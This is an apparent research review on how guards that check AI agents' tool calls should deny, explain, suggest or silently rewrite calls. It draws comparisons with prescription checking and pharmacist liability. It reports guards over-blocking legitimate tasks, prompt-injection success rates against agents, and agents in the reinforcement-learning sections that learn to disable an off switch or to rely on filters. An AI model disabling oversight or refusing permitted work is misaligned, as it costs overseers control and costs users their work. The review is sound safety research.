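Copying could also bring back an error that someone had already corrected. If staff changed a printed prescription by hand, the computer kept the old version. One doctor described antibiotics that the team had stopped on paper but someone prescribed again the next day by copying the electronic order. A silent rewrite could cause the same problem, because an agent that reused its earlier backup call would send the 3 again.

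Feedback might still prevent some slips by helping doctors notice when they make them. Keyworth and colleagues developed a website that showed doctors their errors and asked them to write plans in the form "if this happens, then I will do that". One doctor thought the website could reveal habits such as making the same mistake while on the phone. The researchers haven't tested whether the website reduces errors.

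The London results also suggest that feedback to individual doctors may do little to prevent some errors. About 22% of the errors there were omissions, usually of a medicine the patient had been taking before admission. Reynolds and colleagues thought the hospital's process for checking patients' existing medicines might be largely responsible for these omissions.

When a menu or default causes an error, the people who maintain the software need to know about it at least as much as the doctor does. If pharmacists recorded their amendments, someone could notice that doctors kept choosing the wrong one of two similar drugs and change the menu. This wouldn't require querying every order or interrupting doctors.

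## What do AI agents do when a gate blocks, explains or repairs their calls?

AI agents seem to repeat blocked calls less often, and fix the underlying problem more often, when the gate explains why it blocked the call. They may also complete more tasks, but the evidence for that is weaker. Researchers have built a gate that can work out some corrections by itself, but they haven't yet given those corrections to a working agent. No experiment found so far tests what happens when a gate silently rewrites an agent's calls.

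### How LEANGUARD checks a call

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) compared bare denials with denials that give reasons. They tested their gate on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. An AI model plays the customer. The agent talks to the customer, uses tools to do things like return an item or change a flight, and must follow a written company policy.

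The researchers translated the parts of the policy that concern tool calls into 45 rules in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. When the agent tries to process a return, for example, LEANGUARD holds the call and looks up who owns the order, whether it has arrived and how the customer paid. These facts come from the company's database and the gate's own log, so the agent can't get a call approved just by writing that the customer agreed to it.

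LEANGUARD then applies three kinds of rule. A *permit* makes a class of calls possible, a *requirement* adds a condition, and a *forbid* rules a call out. The gate allows a call only if

(at least one permit holds) and (every applicable requirement holds) and (no applicable forbid holds) and (no rule produces an error).

Because of the last condition, missing data stops a call. Rules can also refer to earlier events. For instance, a rule can require the agent to look up an order's status before changing the order.

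The researchers proved that the gate's decisions match a separate mathematical definition of the rules. The proof doesn't cover whether the rules match the company's policy. People checked that by hand, and two of the rules are stricter than the policy.

When LEANGUARD denies a call, one version of the gate returns only a notice that the call didn't run. The other version also returns the names of the rules that failed, the supporting facts and a hint in plain English, such as a suggestion to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. This second version is a query because the agent still has to work out what to do next.

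### Do reasons help?

Five Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks under three arrangements: no gate, a gate that denied calls without explanation, and a gate that gave reasons for its denials. Each arrangement had 1,390 runs.

| | No gate | Bare denial | Denial with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | None | 983 | 719 |
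| Distinct actions denied | None | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions that agents later carried out properly | None | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

Compared with no gate, bare denials lowered task success by 3.8 percentage points. A drop this large would be very unlikely if bare denials had no effect (p = 0.007). Denials with reasons lowered success by 1.8 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). These results don't establish that adding reasons helps, because the 2.0-point difference between the two kinds of denial could also be due to chance (p = 0.13).

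There is better evidence that reasons change what agents do after a denial. Agents met the missing requirement and then carried out the denied action after 9.1% of denials with reasons, compared with 5.5% of denials without them (p = 0.02). They repeated the same call and were denied again after 22% of denials with reasons, compared with 30% of those without. Blocked calls fell by 27% overall when denials included reasons, but Sankar and colleagues give no significance test for that fall.

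With either kind of denial, about three-quarters of the recovered actions were in tasks that the agent went on to complete. Agents completed only about 35% of tasks in which they received a denial and never recovered from one. Reasons therefore seem to make recoveries more common without making each one more useful. But 14 extra recoveries can't explain all of the roughly 28 extra tasks that agents completed with reasons. The rest may be due to chance or to benefits not counted as recoveries, such as giving up on a forbidden action sooner.

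The largest model seems to contradict the overall pattern, since it completed 75.9% of tasks with bare denials and 71.2% with reasons. But in 35 of the 43 tasks it completed only with bare denials, the run with reasons contained no denials, so the reasons can't have caused the failure. Each task ran only once per arrangement, and the agent and the simulated customer both behave partly at random, so two runs can diverge before the gate denies a call.

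The gate's effect on success also varied by job. In retail, the success rate fell from 73.9% without a gate to 65.3% when the gate only denied calls and 66.0% when it also gave reasons. One of the two overly strict rules applies to retail and helped to stop 158 calls, so it may have caused part of the drop. In the airline and phone-company tasks, agents that received reasons did slightly better than agents without a gate.

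When the researchers ran the 4-billion-parameter model four times on a standard subset of 100 tasks, its success rate fell from 86.5% without a gate to 82.2% with a gate that gave reasons. This kind of gate may therefore still lower the success rate by an amount that the main experiment was too small to detect.

No forbidden call ran under either version of the gate. Without it, agents carried out at least 33 such calls in 28 of the 1,390 runs. The true number may be higher because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether the customer had consented to each action. Bare denials also led to about 50 fewer completed tasks, and whether preventing the forbidden calls justifies that loss depends on how much harm they would do.

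### Most denied calls can't be fixed by editing them

Sankar and colleagues also sorted the 1,613 calls that the policy rules blocked by what it would have taken to put them right:

| What the agent needed | Denials |
|---|---|
| A tool from its own set | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Different argument values | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action had already happened | 191 |
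| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because policy ruled the action out | 153 |

Only 252 denials (15.6%) came from wrong argument values, which a gate could correct by changing a number or a name. In most of the 534 cases at the top of the table, the phone company's agent had tried to operate the customer's phone. Changing the arguments wouldn't help, because the agent has to ask the customer to operate it. A gate also can't supply the customer's approval by editing a call.

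The table also helps explain why the recovery rate was only 9.1%. In 344 cases the agent needed to drop the action altogether, and doing so would not count as recovery. Agents therefore didn't necessarily mishandle the other 90.9% of denied actions.

### A permitted edit may not be the intended one

For the 252 denials that came from argument values, the researchers had Lean search for a correction without the agent's help. If *x* stands for the original arguments, the search looks for new arguments *x′* in a list of up to 32 candidates such that

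EditOK(*x*, *x′*) holds and the gate would allow *x′*.

EditOK is the developer's definition of which changes preserve the user's intent. Suppose an account has 40 units left from a budget of 100, and the agent tries to spend 70. If the task allows a smaller amount, the search can reduce the 70 to 40.

Lean proves that the policy permits the new call, but whether the user would want it depends on how well the developer wrote EditOK. In the backup example, 30, 90 and 365 would all pass, but an operator who meant three months would want only 90.

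The search found a permitted edit for 88 of the 252 denials, typically in two milliseconds. Sixty-four of these edits sent a refund to the order's original payment method. If the customer never said where to send the money and the agent entered the wrong card, the edit almost certainly does what the customer wants. But if the customer asked for the refund on a new card because they had closed the old account, the edit follows the rule and sends the money to the closed account. In that case, the customer needs to hear about the rule before the refund goes out.

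Another 18 edits switched the payment for a flight change from a travel certificate to a card. This is riskier because it spends the customer's money. Someone willing to use a certificate may not want to pay $200 for the same change, and might keep the original flight instead. The edit would be reasonable if the customer had already agreed to either form of payment, but a gate with access only to the call can't check that.

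Four more edits concerned phone bills. In one, the agent had requested payment of a bill that wasn't yet overdue, and the search substituted the customer's overdue bill. In another run with the same bills, an agent made that switch itself and completed the task.

In LEANGUARD, a customer's confirmation covers only the exact action and arguments the customer saw, so agreeing to one refund doesn't authorise a different one. If LEANGUARD made these edits live, it should therefore have to ask the customer again whenever it redirected a refund, which would turn much of the repair back into a query.

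The researchers ran the search after the tasks had ended, so no agent received a repair. There is some indirect evidence that the repairs were good. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same correction by itself, and it completed the task in 16 of those 22, compared with only 7 of the other 66. But an agent that can find the right correction is probably also better at the rest of the task, so a gate that gave every agent the correction might raise the completion rate by much less than this difference.

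More capable agents may also benefit less from these repairs. The two smallest models made 179 of the 252 argument mistakes. The largest made six, and the search couldn't repair any of them.

### Suggesting a correction instead of making it

A gate can also propose a corrected call and leave the agent to issue it. This could solve a problem shown in *MENTOR* (2026), where a rule-based gate called AgentSpec blocked an agent's attempt to book business class in 13 of 20 runs without telling it what to do instead. In 5 runs, the agent booked no flight. MENTOR responds with an exact call that the rules allow, either a corrected version of the blocked call or a step that has to come first.

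The agent can check the suggestion against its instructions or ask the user before booking anything, as it can with any query. A suggestion is therefore safer than a silent rewrite when the gate has found a permitted call but can't determine whether anyone wants it.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a similar feature that uses 37 rules to suggest safer commands. If an agent tries to let every user of a computer change a file (`chmod 777`), the gate suggests letting only the owner change it (`chmod 755`). That is usually sensible, but it would defeat the purpose if the user wanted colleagues to edit the file. Yang's main results measure how accurately the gate judges commands (95.0% on 300 test scenarios), not what agents do with its suggestions.

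### Feedback when someone attacks the agent

Much of the research on feedback concerns *prompt injection*, in which an attacker adds instructions to text that the agent will read. The user's own request is usually legitimate, so a gate that stops everything blocks both the attack and the work the user wanted.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, trained a guard model called Tri-Guard to choose whether to let an agent proceed, instruct it to refuse the task, or return its plan with feedback so that it can remove the harmful part. The agent gets up to three chances to revise.

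In tests of four agent models against two kinds of injection, attacks succeeded on average 74.45% of the time without a guard and 10.42% with Tri-Guard, while completion of the user's task rose from 28.45% to 68.60%. Completion rose so much because the attacks had been diverting the agents from their work. Feedback would probably help less when an agent makes an honest mistake about backups, because no attack is diverting it.

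A more useful comparison is between Tri-Guard and the model it was trained from, which had the same three options. With the original model, agents refused 53–61% of the time and completed about 26% of users' tasks. With Tri-Guard, they refused 16–25% of the time and completed 65–73%, but attacks succeeded 8–13% of the time, up from 5–6%. Sending more plans back for revision saved a lot of legitimate work but let some extra attacks through.

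Most exchanges between the agents and the guard were also short. Of 1,885 plans that Tri-Guard sent back, 93.4% needed only one more round before it returned a verdict of proceed or refuse, and 2.5% reached the limit on attempts.

An earlier system, *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026), uses a guard model that judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed call is connected to an attack, and whether the call itself is safe. The guard model gives the agent a short analysis along with its verdict. *ToolSafe* reports that this feedback reduced harmful calls by 65% on average and raised completion of harmless tasks under prompt injection by about 10%.

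Sun and colleagues got less encouraging results from ToolSafe. When attackers planted instructions in tool results, adding ToolSafe to an unguarded agent running on the model Kimi-2.5 cut the attack success rate from 60.17% to 2.89%, but it also cut the share of users' tasks completed from 57.72% to 10.05%. They call ToolSafe's hints generic, giving the example "Perhaps you should try other safer tool calls". Sun and colleagues were promoting a rival system, but their criticism is plausible because such a hint gives the agent little more information than a bare denial would.

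Sankar and colleagues tried ToolSafe on their customer-service tasks, which involved no attacks. Agents completed 71.6% of the tasks with ToolSafe and 72.7% without a gate. They broke the rules in 22 runs with ToolSafe and 28 without a gate, a difference that could be due to chance.

Even a good explanation can't help if the gate leaves the agent no permitted way to do the job. In a separate prompt-injection test, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change it. Attacks that came through the user's own request succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%. But agents completed 12.5% of harmless tasks, down from 53.1%, even though the gate explained its denials. In the phone-company tasks, which rarely required changes, completion stayed at about 75%.

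Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) also found in *StepGuard* that guarding an agent can make it less useful. On a benchmark of harmful requests and harmless counterparts, their guard cut the agent's score for malicious actions from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of the harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. They note that anyone who deploys such a guard still needs a policy for revising blocked actions.

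### Feedback on ordinary mistakes

In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested blocking with and without a chance to revise. Four models worked through 400 scenarios involving payments, health records, email, files and system administration. Agents took unsafe actions in 10.6% of runs without a guard, 7.7% when a guard checked each call first, and 7.1% when the guard could also send blocked calls back for revision.

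The check alone made a significant difference (p = 0.027), but the extra benefit from revision could easily be due to chance (p = 0.614). The 1,600 runs included only 31 attempts at revision, so the experiment could have missed a worthwhile benefit. None of those attempts replaced one unsafe call with another.

Verma and colleagues report that agents completed 70–71% of tasks under every arrangement, but a figure caption in the same paper gives 34–38%. Both ranges suggest that the guard made little difference to completion, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat the result with caution.

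The same researchers ran an experiment on written answers that bears more directly on who should make a correction. They took 426 answers that had scored badly on an automated review of qualities such as safety, privacy and reliability. They then had the original model try again without feedback, had it revise the answer using feedback, or gave the answer to a different model to rewrite. Each method allowed up to three attempts.

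| Who corrected the answer | Answers that passed the review | Average usefulness out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, without feedback | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| The original model, with feedback | 60.3% | 4.78 |
| A different model, with feedback | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The original answers had scored 4.70 for usefulness, so the other model's rewrites lowered the score by about 22%. That model was very good at satisfying the reviewer but often made the answer less helpful. A gate that corrects tool calls could have the same problem, because it can check its edit against the policy more easily than against what the user wanted. However, the rewriting model was safety-tuned and had been told to satisfy the review on every point. A more capable model with different instructions might have preserved more of the original answer.

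*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether feedback can help an agent complete tasks it would otherwise fail. Its 580 scenarios cover jobs such as managing a calendar and answering customers. Before each tool call, three automated checks look for bad arguments, missing steps and unnecessary calls. If the call fails any check, the agent gets feedback and up to two more tries. If those also fail, the software blocks the call and alerts a person.

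Without these checks, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of the scenarios. With them, it passed 30 of those 151 but failed 2 of the 429 it had passed before. Across six models, the checks raised scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points. The checks weren't compared with denials that gave no explanation, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped write the scenarios, ran the checks and graded the results, which may have made the checks look more effective than they were.

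The agents' mistakes are another reason to doubt that editing arguments would fix most problems. Of the Claude Opus 4.5 agent's action errors, 45.8% were missing calls and 15.4% were wrong or missing arguments. A gate can tell an agent that it forgot to check for calendar conflicts, but it can't edit a call that the agent never proposed.

Feedback also depends on the gate noticing the problem. *OSGUARD* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested an agent on 45 ordinary computer tasks in which an easy shortcut would do damage. In one, the agent has to clear the user's YouTube history without deleting the rest of their browsing history. A second model checked each action, explained its objections and allowed up to two retries.

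The agent completed 28 of the 45 tasks safely both with and without this guard, though not the same 28. Unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15. The feedback turned only one unsafe run into a safe one. Two other tasks ended because the agent ran out of retries. Without the guard, the agent had completed one of these safely and the other unsafely.

The guard's judgement probably explains much of this. In a separate test on single actions, the guard was right 79.9% of the time overall but only 50% of the time on actions from tasks like these. When a gate misses a dangerous call, the agent gets no explanation to act on, and the gate can't rewrite the call correctly either.

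### Would an agent notice a silent rewrite?

A search of research papers found no experiment in which a gate silently changed an agent's calls while it worked. Developers' bug reports, which the search didn't cover, may describe agents that were confused by edited arguments. LangChain's advice to keep edits small suggests that such problems may occur, but it doesn't measure them.

Some designers would change the agent's record as well as the call. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a Modify operation that returns the new version to the agent "as if it had been the original". For example, Modify could replace a sensitive identifier with a code that stands for it.

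In the backup case, the agent's record would then show 30 days, and the agent would truthfully report deleting backups older than that. But the record would also show the agent making a call it never wrote, with no sign that it had mistakenly written 3. If the agent had already told the user it was about to delete everything older than three days, that message would contradict the record and the report.

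Research on faulty tools gives some idea of whether agents would notice a mismatch. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) examines tools that return a believable but wrong result without an error message, for example when an agent asks a catalogue how many samples meet two conditions. An agent with no protection gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time in these tests. After a silent rewrite, the result would be accurate, but the agent would have to notice that it didn't fit its request.

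Telling the agent may not be enough either. When a consistency check warned the agent that a result had failed, it still reported the suspect figure in 64.4% of runs. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that existing guards stopped less than 38% of the attacks they detected.

A note that a gate changed 3 to 30 might work better than these warnings, because it gives the agent the correct value to report. But the agent could still overlook the note and report 3. If the gate queries the agent instead, an agent that ignores the explanation and sends 3 again is denied again, so the protected backups stay where they are.

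## Does training under silent correction change what an agent learns?

Experiments with simulated robots suggest that it does. If a gate silently corrects an agent's mistakes during training, the agent can perform well behind the gate and badly without it, because the agent earns its reward whether or not it proposes the right action. Taking away some reward for each correction helps a lot, but doesn't guarantee safety. No experiment found so far tests this on an agent built from a language model.

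In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned higher rewards. Its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. In a language-model agent, the model provides the policy, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make some outputs more likely.

### When the gate changes the action

Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the action an agent chooses is the one that runs. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, dropped this assumption. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* describes a task as

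(S, A, P_S, P_A, R, γ).

S is the set of situations the agent can be in, and A the set of actions. P_S gives the probability that an action in one situation leads to another situation, R is the reward, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The ordinary version has all of these too. This version adds P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action *a* runs in situation *s* when the agent's policy is π. Without a gate, this equals π(a | s), the probability that the agent chooses *a*.

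Suppose the backup agent proposes an age limit of 3 days 80% of the time and 30 days otherwise, and a gate raises every value below 30 to 30. Then π(3 | s) is 0.8, but P_A(3 | π, s) is 0 and P_A(30 | π, s) is 1. The same formula can describe a person who interrupts a robot or a damaged motor that moves the robot the wrong way.

### Which action gets the credit?

A simple learning algorithm keeps an estimate, Q, of the reward each action earns. After each attempt it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward it received:

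Q(a) ← Q(a) + α × [r − Q(a)]

Here *r* is the reward and α is the step size. Suppose α is 0.5 and the estimates for 3 and 30 both start at 0. The agent happens to propose 3, but the gate runs 30 instead, which deletes the 60 unprotected backups. An automatic check finds free disk space and no missing protected files, so the reward is +1.

The algorithm now updates the estimate for either 3 or 30. If it credits the proposal, Q(3) becomes 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. If it credits the executed action, Q(30) becomes 0.5 instead. From then on, the agent proposes whichever value has the higher estimate.

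| After | Credit to the proposal: Q(3) | Q(30) | Credit to the executed action: Q(3) | Q(30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 runs | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 runs | 0.875 | 0 | 0 | 0.875 |

If training credits the proposed action, the agent grows more confident in proposing 3 with every run, and it deletes protected backups if it later runs without the gate. If training credits the executed action, the agent proposes 30 from the second run onwards and no longer needs the gate for this task.

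Occasionally trying 30 wouldn't fully solve the problem in the left half of the table. The agent would find that 30 also earns +1, so the two estimates would end up equal and the reward wouldn't favour the correct value.

Crediting the executed action has a weakness too, because it trains the agent to propose whatever the gate substitutes. If the operator wanted 90, the gate substitutes 30, and the automatic check doesn't detect the error, the agent learns to propose 30.

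### Some algorithms ignore the gate and others adapt to it

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, updates its estimate for the action that ran. Langlois and Everitt proved that it settles on the policy that would be best if nobody changed its actions. They proved the same for a version of another algorithm, Sarsa, whose updates use the action its own policy would choose next. Other methods adapt to the changes to varying degrees. Methods that score a whole policy by its total reward adapt fully, so they can learn to avoid an overseer's interventions.

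An agent that ignores its gate therefore has no incentive to get around it. In a small simulated world with an off switch, the algorithms that ignore modifications left the switch alone, while those that adapt learned to disable it. In another world, drinking a bottle of whisky earned a small reward but then made many of the agent's later moves random. There, the algorithms that ignore modifications drank the whisky, and those that adapt didn't.

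Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would have learned to avoid the whisky if the developer had recorded the action the agent chose, before the whisky changed it. What an agent learns depends on both the algorithm and which action the developer records.

The proof for Q-learning also requires every action to keep running in every situation, and a strict gate breaks that condition. If the gate always changes 3 to 30, 3 never runs and its estimate never changes. In the table that estimate was 0, so the agent switched to 30. If the estimate for 3 had started at 2, the agent would have kept proposing 3 indefinitely while the estimate for 30 rose towards 1.

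Even if the 3 sometimes ran, the agent would learn to avoid it only if the reward reflected the harm. If the reward measured only free disk space, deleting 87 backups would beat deleting 60, and an agent trained with Q-learning would keep proposing 3. The problem would at least keep appearing in the gate's log. Langlois and Everitt similarly argue that agents that ignore oversight may be preferable, even though they get less reward, because they make a badly designed reward obvious.

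### Replacing, forbidding and penalising

Robotics researchers often correct actions during training so that a learner doesn't crash a drone while it experiments. This practice is known as *shielding* or safety filtering. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed methods that guarantee safety throughout training and sorted them into three groups:

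| Method | What happens to an unsafe action | Equivalent for the backup call |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A safe action takes its place, perhaps a random one or a fail-safe | Delete nothing |
| Projection | The nearest safe action takes its place | Change 3 to 30 |
| Masking | The agent can't choose it at all | A tool that accepts only values of 30 or more |

In tests with five learning algorithms and ten training runs each, all three methods kept a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone safe. Replacement earned the most reward on average.

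Krasowski and colleagues also compared ways of recording a changed action in the drone task. Recording the agent's proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, for both replacement and projection. Recording the executed action instead helped with projection but hurt with replacement. They think this is probably because a replacement can be an action the agent would hardly ever have chosen. *On-policy* algorithms are meant to learn from choices their current policy made, so such an action distorts their learning.

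The easy fix suggested by the backup example is limited because, according to *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024), on-policy algorithms must store the agent's original proposal, not the corrected action. Developers commonly train language models with on-policy methods, so without further precautions the proposed 3 would get the credit.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls part of the problem *action aliasing*. If a gate maps many unsafe actions to the same safe one, they all earn the same reward, and the learner can't tell which was closest to being right. With the backup gate, every limit from 1 to 29 days earns the same reward as 30.

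In one illustration, a learner controlling a drone found the best safe action after 50 updates when its actions were not corrected. When the environment silently corrected unsafe actions, the learner got stuck proposing an unsafe action, and even the corrected version wasn't the best action. The uncorrected learner could find out how bad dangerous actions were by trying them, which is acceptable only in a simulation.

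The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

new reward = *r* − *w* × (proposed value − executed value)²

With *w* set to 0.001, a proposal of 3 earns 1 − 0.001 × 27² = 0.271, a proposal of 20 earns 0.9, and a proposal of 30 earns the full 1. The agent now has a reason to move towards 30, even though the gate runs the same call each time. The penalty discloses to the learning algorithm that a correction took place and how large it was.

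However, the agent can't learn from the penalty whether the gate was right. Proposals of 30 and 90 both avoid the penalty, so only the task reward can teach the agent that the operator wanted 90. Krasowski and colleagues also warn that a penalty may fail if the agent finds an unintended way to avoid it. For example, a backup agent might learn never to delete anything.

### What happens when the gate comes off?

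In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) report the clearest test of silent correction. They trained simulated agents to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. A filter checked each proposed velocity and, if it was unsafe, made the smallest change that satisfied a safety condition. Some agents trained with the filter, some with a penalty for unsafe proposals, some with both and some with neither. They then measured how often each agent reached the goal in 1,000 random layouts.

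| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

The agent that trained with only the filter did worse without it than the agent that had never had any protection. It had presumably learned to head for the goal and let the filter steer it round obstacles, while the unprotected agent had hit some and lost reward for it. Yang and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so the gap between 38.7% and 51.4% may not be reliable, though the drop from 98.8% to 38.7% is much less likely to be due to chance.

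The penalty seems to account for nearly all of the learning, since adding the filter raised success without protection only from 91.9% to 92.7%. The filter still prevented collisions during training. Yang and colleagues also used the combined method to train a humanoid robot, which then climbed stairs and avoided obstacles in the real world with no filter running.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that the size of the penalty matters. They trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt, and scored it out of 250 on how closely it followed the path.

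| Training | Score with the filter on | Score with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |
| No filter and no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |

With a weak penalty, the drone could barely follow the path without its filter. A stronger penalty removed this dependence and lowered the score only slightly, although at a weight of 10 the results without the filter varied a lot. A weight of 1 worked best for a drone that keeps its filter but was a poor choice for one that might lose it.

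A drone can score well without the filter and still fly unsafely. Every version broke the limits once the researchers switched the filter off, though larger penalties led to fewer violations. The drone in the bottom row scored best without the filter partly because the figure of eight extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so it could follow the path more closely by leaving that area. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on even after training with penalties.

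### If the gate never comes off

An agent's dependence on a safety filter matters less if the filter is permanent. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering need not lower the performance an agent eventually reaches, provided the filter permits enough safe behaviour. The agent can ignore safety and concentrate on its task because the filter remains in place.

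Training with the filter can work better than adding it later. The drone that trained without a filter scored 222.1 on its own but only 200.2 when the researchers added one, because it kept proposing actions that the filter had to change. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it "critical" to use the same filter in training and deployment, so that the agent learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) also trains through a filter, with no safety term in the task reward, and relies on the agent to adapt to the interventions.

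An agent can also come to need fewer corrections. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a simulated drifting car whose filter intervened heavily early in training and much less later. Early on, the car lost reward despite the corrections because it strayed so far from its path that the attempt ended. The backup agent gets no such signal, because it receives full reward when the gate corrects its action.

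A permanent gate can also stop an agent from discovering good actions. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) notes that if a supervisor always forbids an action in some situation, the agent never learns that action's value and may settle for a worse policy. Chen instead proposes basing the decision on how the agent reached that situation. If a robot tends to break down after two right turns in a row, the supervisor can block only the second turn, so the robot can still try turning right anywhere. Similarly, an agent can't learn when a limit under 30 is appropriate if the gate blocks every such limit, but it can if the gate checks for an exemption first.

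### What this means for language-model agents

The published work on language models trains the gate rather than the agent. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) trains a small Llama model with reinforcement learning to act as a gate in simulated driving and shopping. *ToolSafe* also trains its gate with reinforcement learning, then tests it with ready-made agent models. Sun and colleagues trained their gate too. A limited search found no paper from 2025 or 2026 that trains the agent itself with a gate in the loop, though AI companies may do this without publishing it.

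The robot results therefore apply to language-model agents only by analogy. A drone's filter changes a few numbers many times a second, and the size of each change is easy to measure. There is no obvious way to measure the distance between emailing a customer and emailing a colleague, so a penalty proportional to the correction may make little sense. A fixed penalty could still work, as it did in the experiments by Krasowski and colleagues.

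Silent rewriting would most likely affect a language model through training on past runs. Suppose a developer collects runs that ended well and trains the model to produce more like them. After a silent rewrite, the agent's record contains the 3 followed by a success, so training would make the 3 more likely. A disclosed rewrite also leaves the 3 in the record, but with a note that would let the developer remove the faulty call or change the 3 to 30.

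Querying the agent doesn't automatically avoid the problem. The agent sends a new call with 30, which training should encourage, but the rejected call is still part of the run. An algorithm that gives every step of a successful run the same credit would reinforce both calls, so the developer would need to leave rejected calls out of the training data or penalise them.

If nobody trains the model again, corrections during use can't change it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compares a finished policy to a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps working as before, though its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Similarly, the training process can adapt to an oversight layer, but the finished policy generally can't.

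A language-model agent can still adjust within a task by reading what has happened so far. Sankar and colleagues, for example, found fewer repeated calls after denials that gave reasons. An agent can't adjust this way after a silent rewrite because it never sees the correction.

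## Who answers for an action that the checker changed?

Courts have made pharmacists share the blame with doctors for filling doubtful prescriptions. Regulators have also disciplined pharmacists for changing prescriptions without permission, in one case even though no patient was harmed. It is less clear who is responsible when a checker rewrites an agent's call. Several people or companies may have contributed to the call, and unless somebody keeps both the original and the rewritten version, it may be impossible to work out who did what.

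### Passing on a doubtful order

In *Dwyer v Roderick*, an English case from the early 1980s, a pharmacist followed a doctor's directions literally and dispensed an overdose of a migraine drug. The patient developed gangrene and lost several toes. According to Byrne's *The Pharmacist's Liability in the Tort of Negligence and Product Liability Law* (2012), the doctor was liable for 60% of the damages and the pharmacist for 40%, because the pharmacist had failed to query the dose.

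*Importance of legible prescriptions* (Mullan, 1989) describes a case, *Prendergast v Sam & Dee*, in which the pharmacist's share of the responsibility was larger. A doctor prescribed the antibiotic Amoxil in such poor handwriting that the pharmacist read it as Daonil, a diabetes drug. The patient, who had asthma and a chest infection but not diabetes, suffered permanent brain damage. The High Court held the pharmacist 75% responsible.

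The doctor's lawyers argued on appeal that the rest of the prescription should have alerted the pharmacist. The strength was right for Amoxil but wrong for Daonil. The prescription called for three doses a day, when patients usually take Daonil once a day, and it covered only seven days. It also listed asthma medicines, and the patient hadn't claimed the free treatment that people with diabetes receive. The lawyers said the pharmacist should have called the doctor, and that by not calling he broke the link between the handwriting and the injury. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the pharmacist's negligence didn't excuse the doctor's and that the mix-up was still foreseeable.

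An American court gave the pharmacist 65% of the blame in a case about suppositories. *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (1986), a commentary on that decision, notes that the pharmacists' shares were large in both that case and the migraine case, even though the courts considered the doctor primarily responsible. The shares depended on the facts of each case, so they don't give a formula for dividing blame.

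The High Court of Justice's *Horton v Evans & Anor* (2006) explains in more detail what a checker should do after noticing something odd. Cathy Horton had taken 0.5 mg of dexamethasone, a steroid, every day for years. In July 2001 her doctor mistakenly prescribed 4 mg tablets. The pharmacist saw on his computer that all seven of her earlier prescriptions had been for 0.5 mg tablets. He looked up the drug, found that the usual range was 0.5 to 10 mg a day, and dispensed the prescription without asking anyone.

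The judge found the pharmacist negligent. The reference book could show that 4 mg was a reasonable dose for some patients, but not that the doctor had meant to prescribe it for this one. The pharmacy's own manual told staff to query any change in strength with the patient or the prescriber. One expert thought that if the pharmacist couldn't reach either, supplying the tablets might have been safer than withholding them. The judge disagreed, because a few days without a very low dose carried much less risk than a dose many times higher.

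A gate that checks only whether a value falls within a permitted range is doing what this pharmacist did.

A checker who notices a problem also needs to ask someone who can resolve it. In 2015 an Australian pharmacist immediately recognised that a daily dose of methotrexate, prescribed for a skin condition, looked wrong. She spoke to the patient's daughter, who was unlikely to know what dose the doctor intended, and still dispensed the drug. The patient died of complications from methotrexate poisoning. A tribunal reprimanded the pharmacist and ordered further education, according to the Pharmacy Board of Australia's *Tribunal reprimands pharmacist for unsafe dispensing* (2021).

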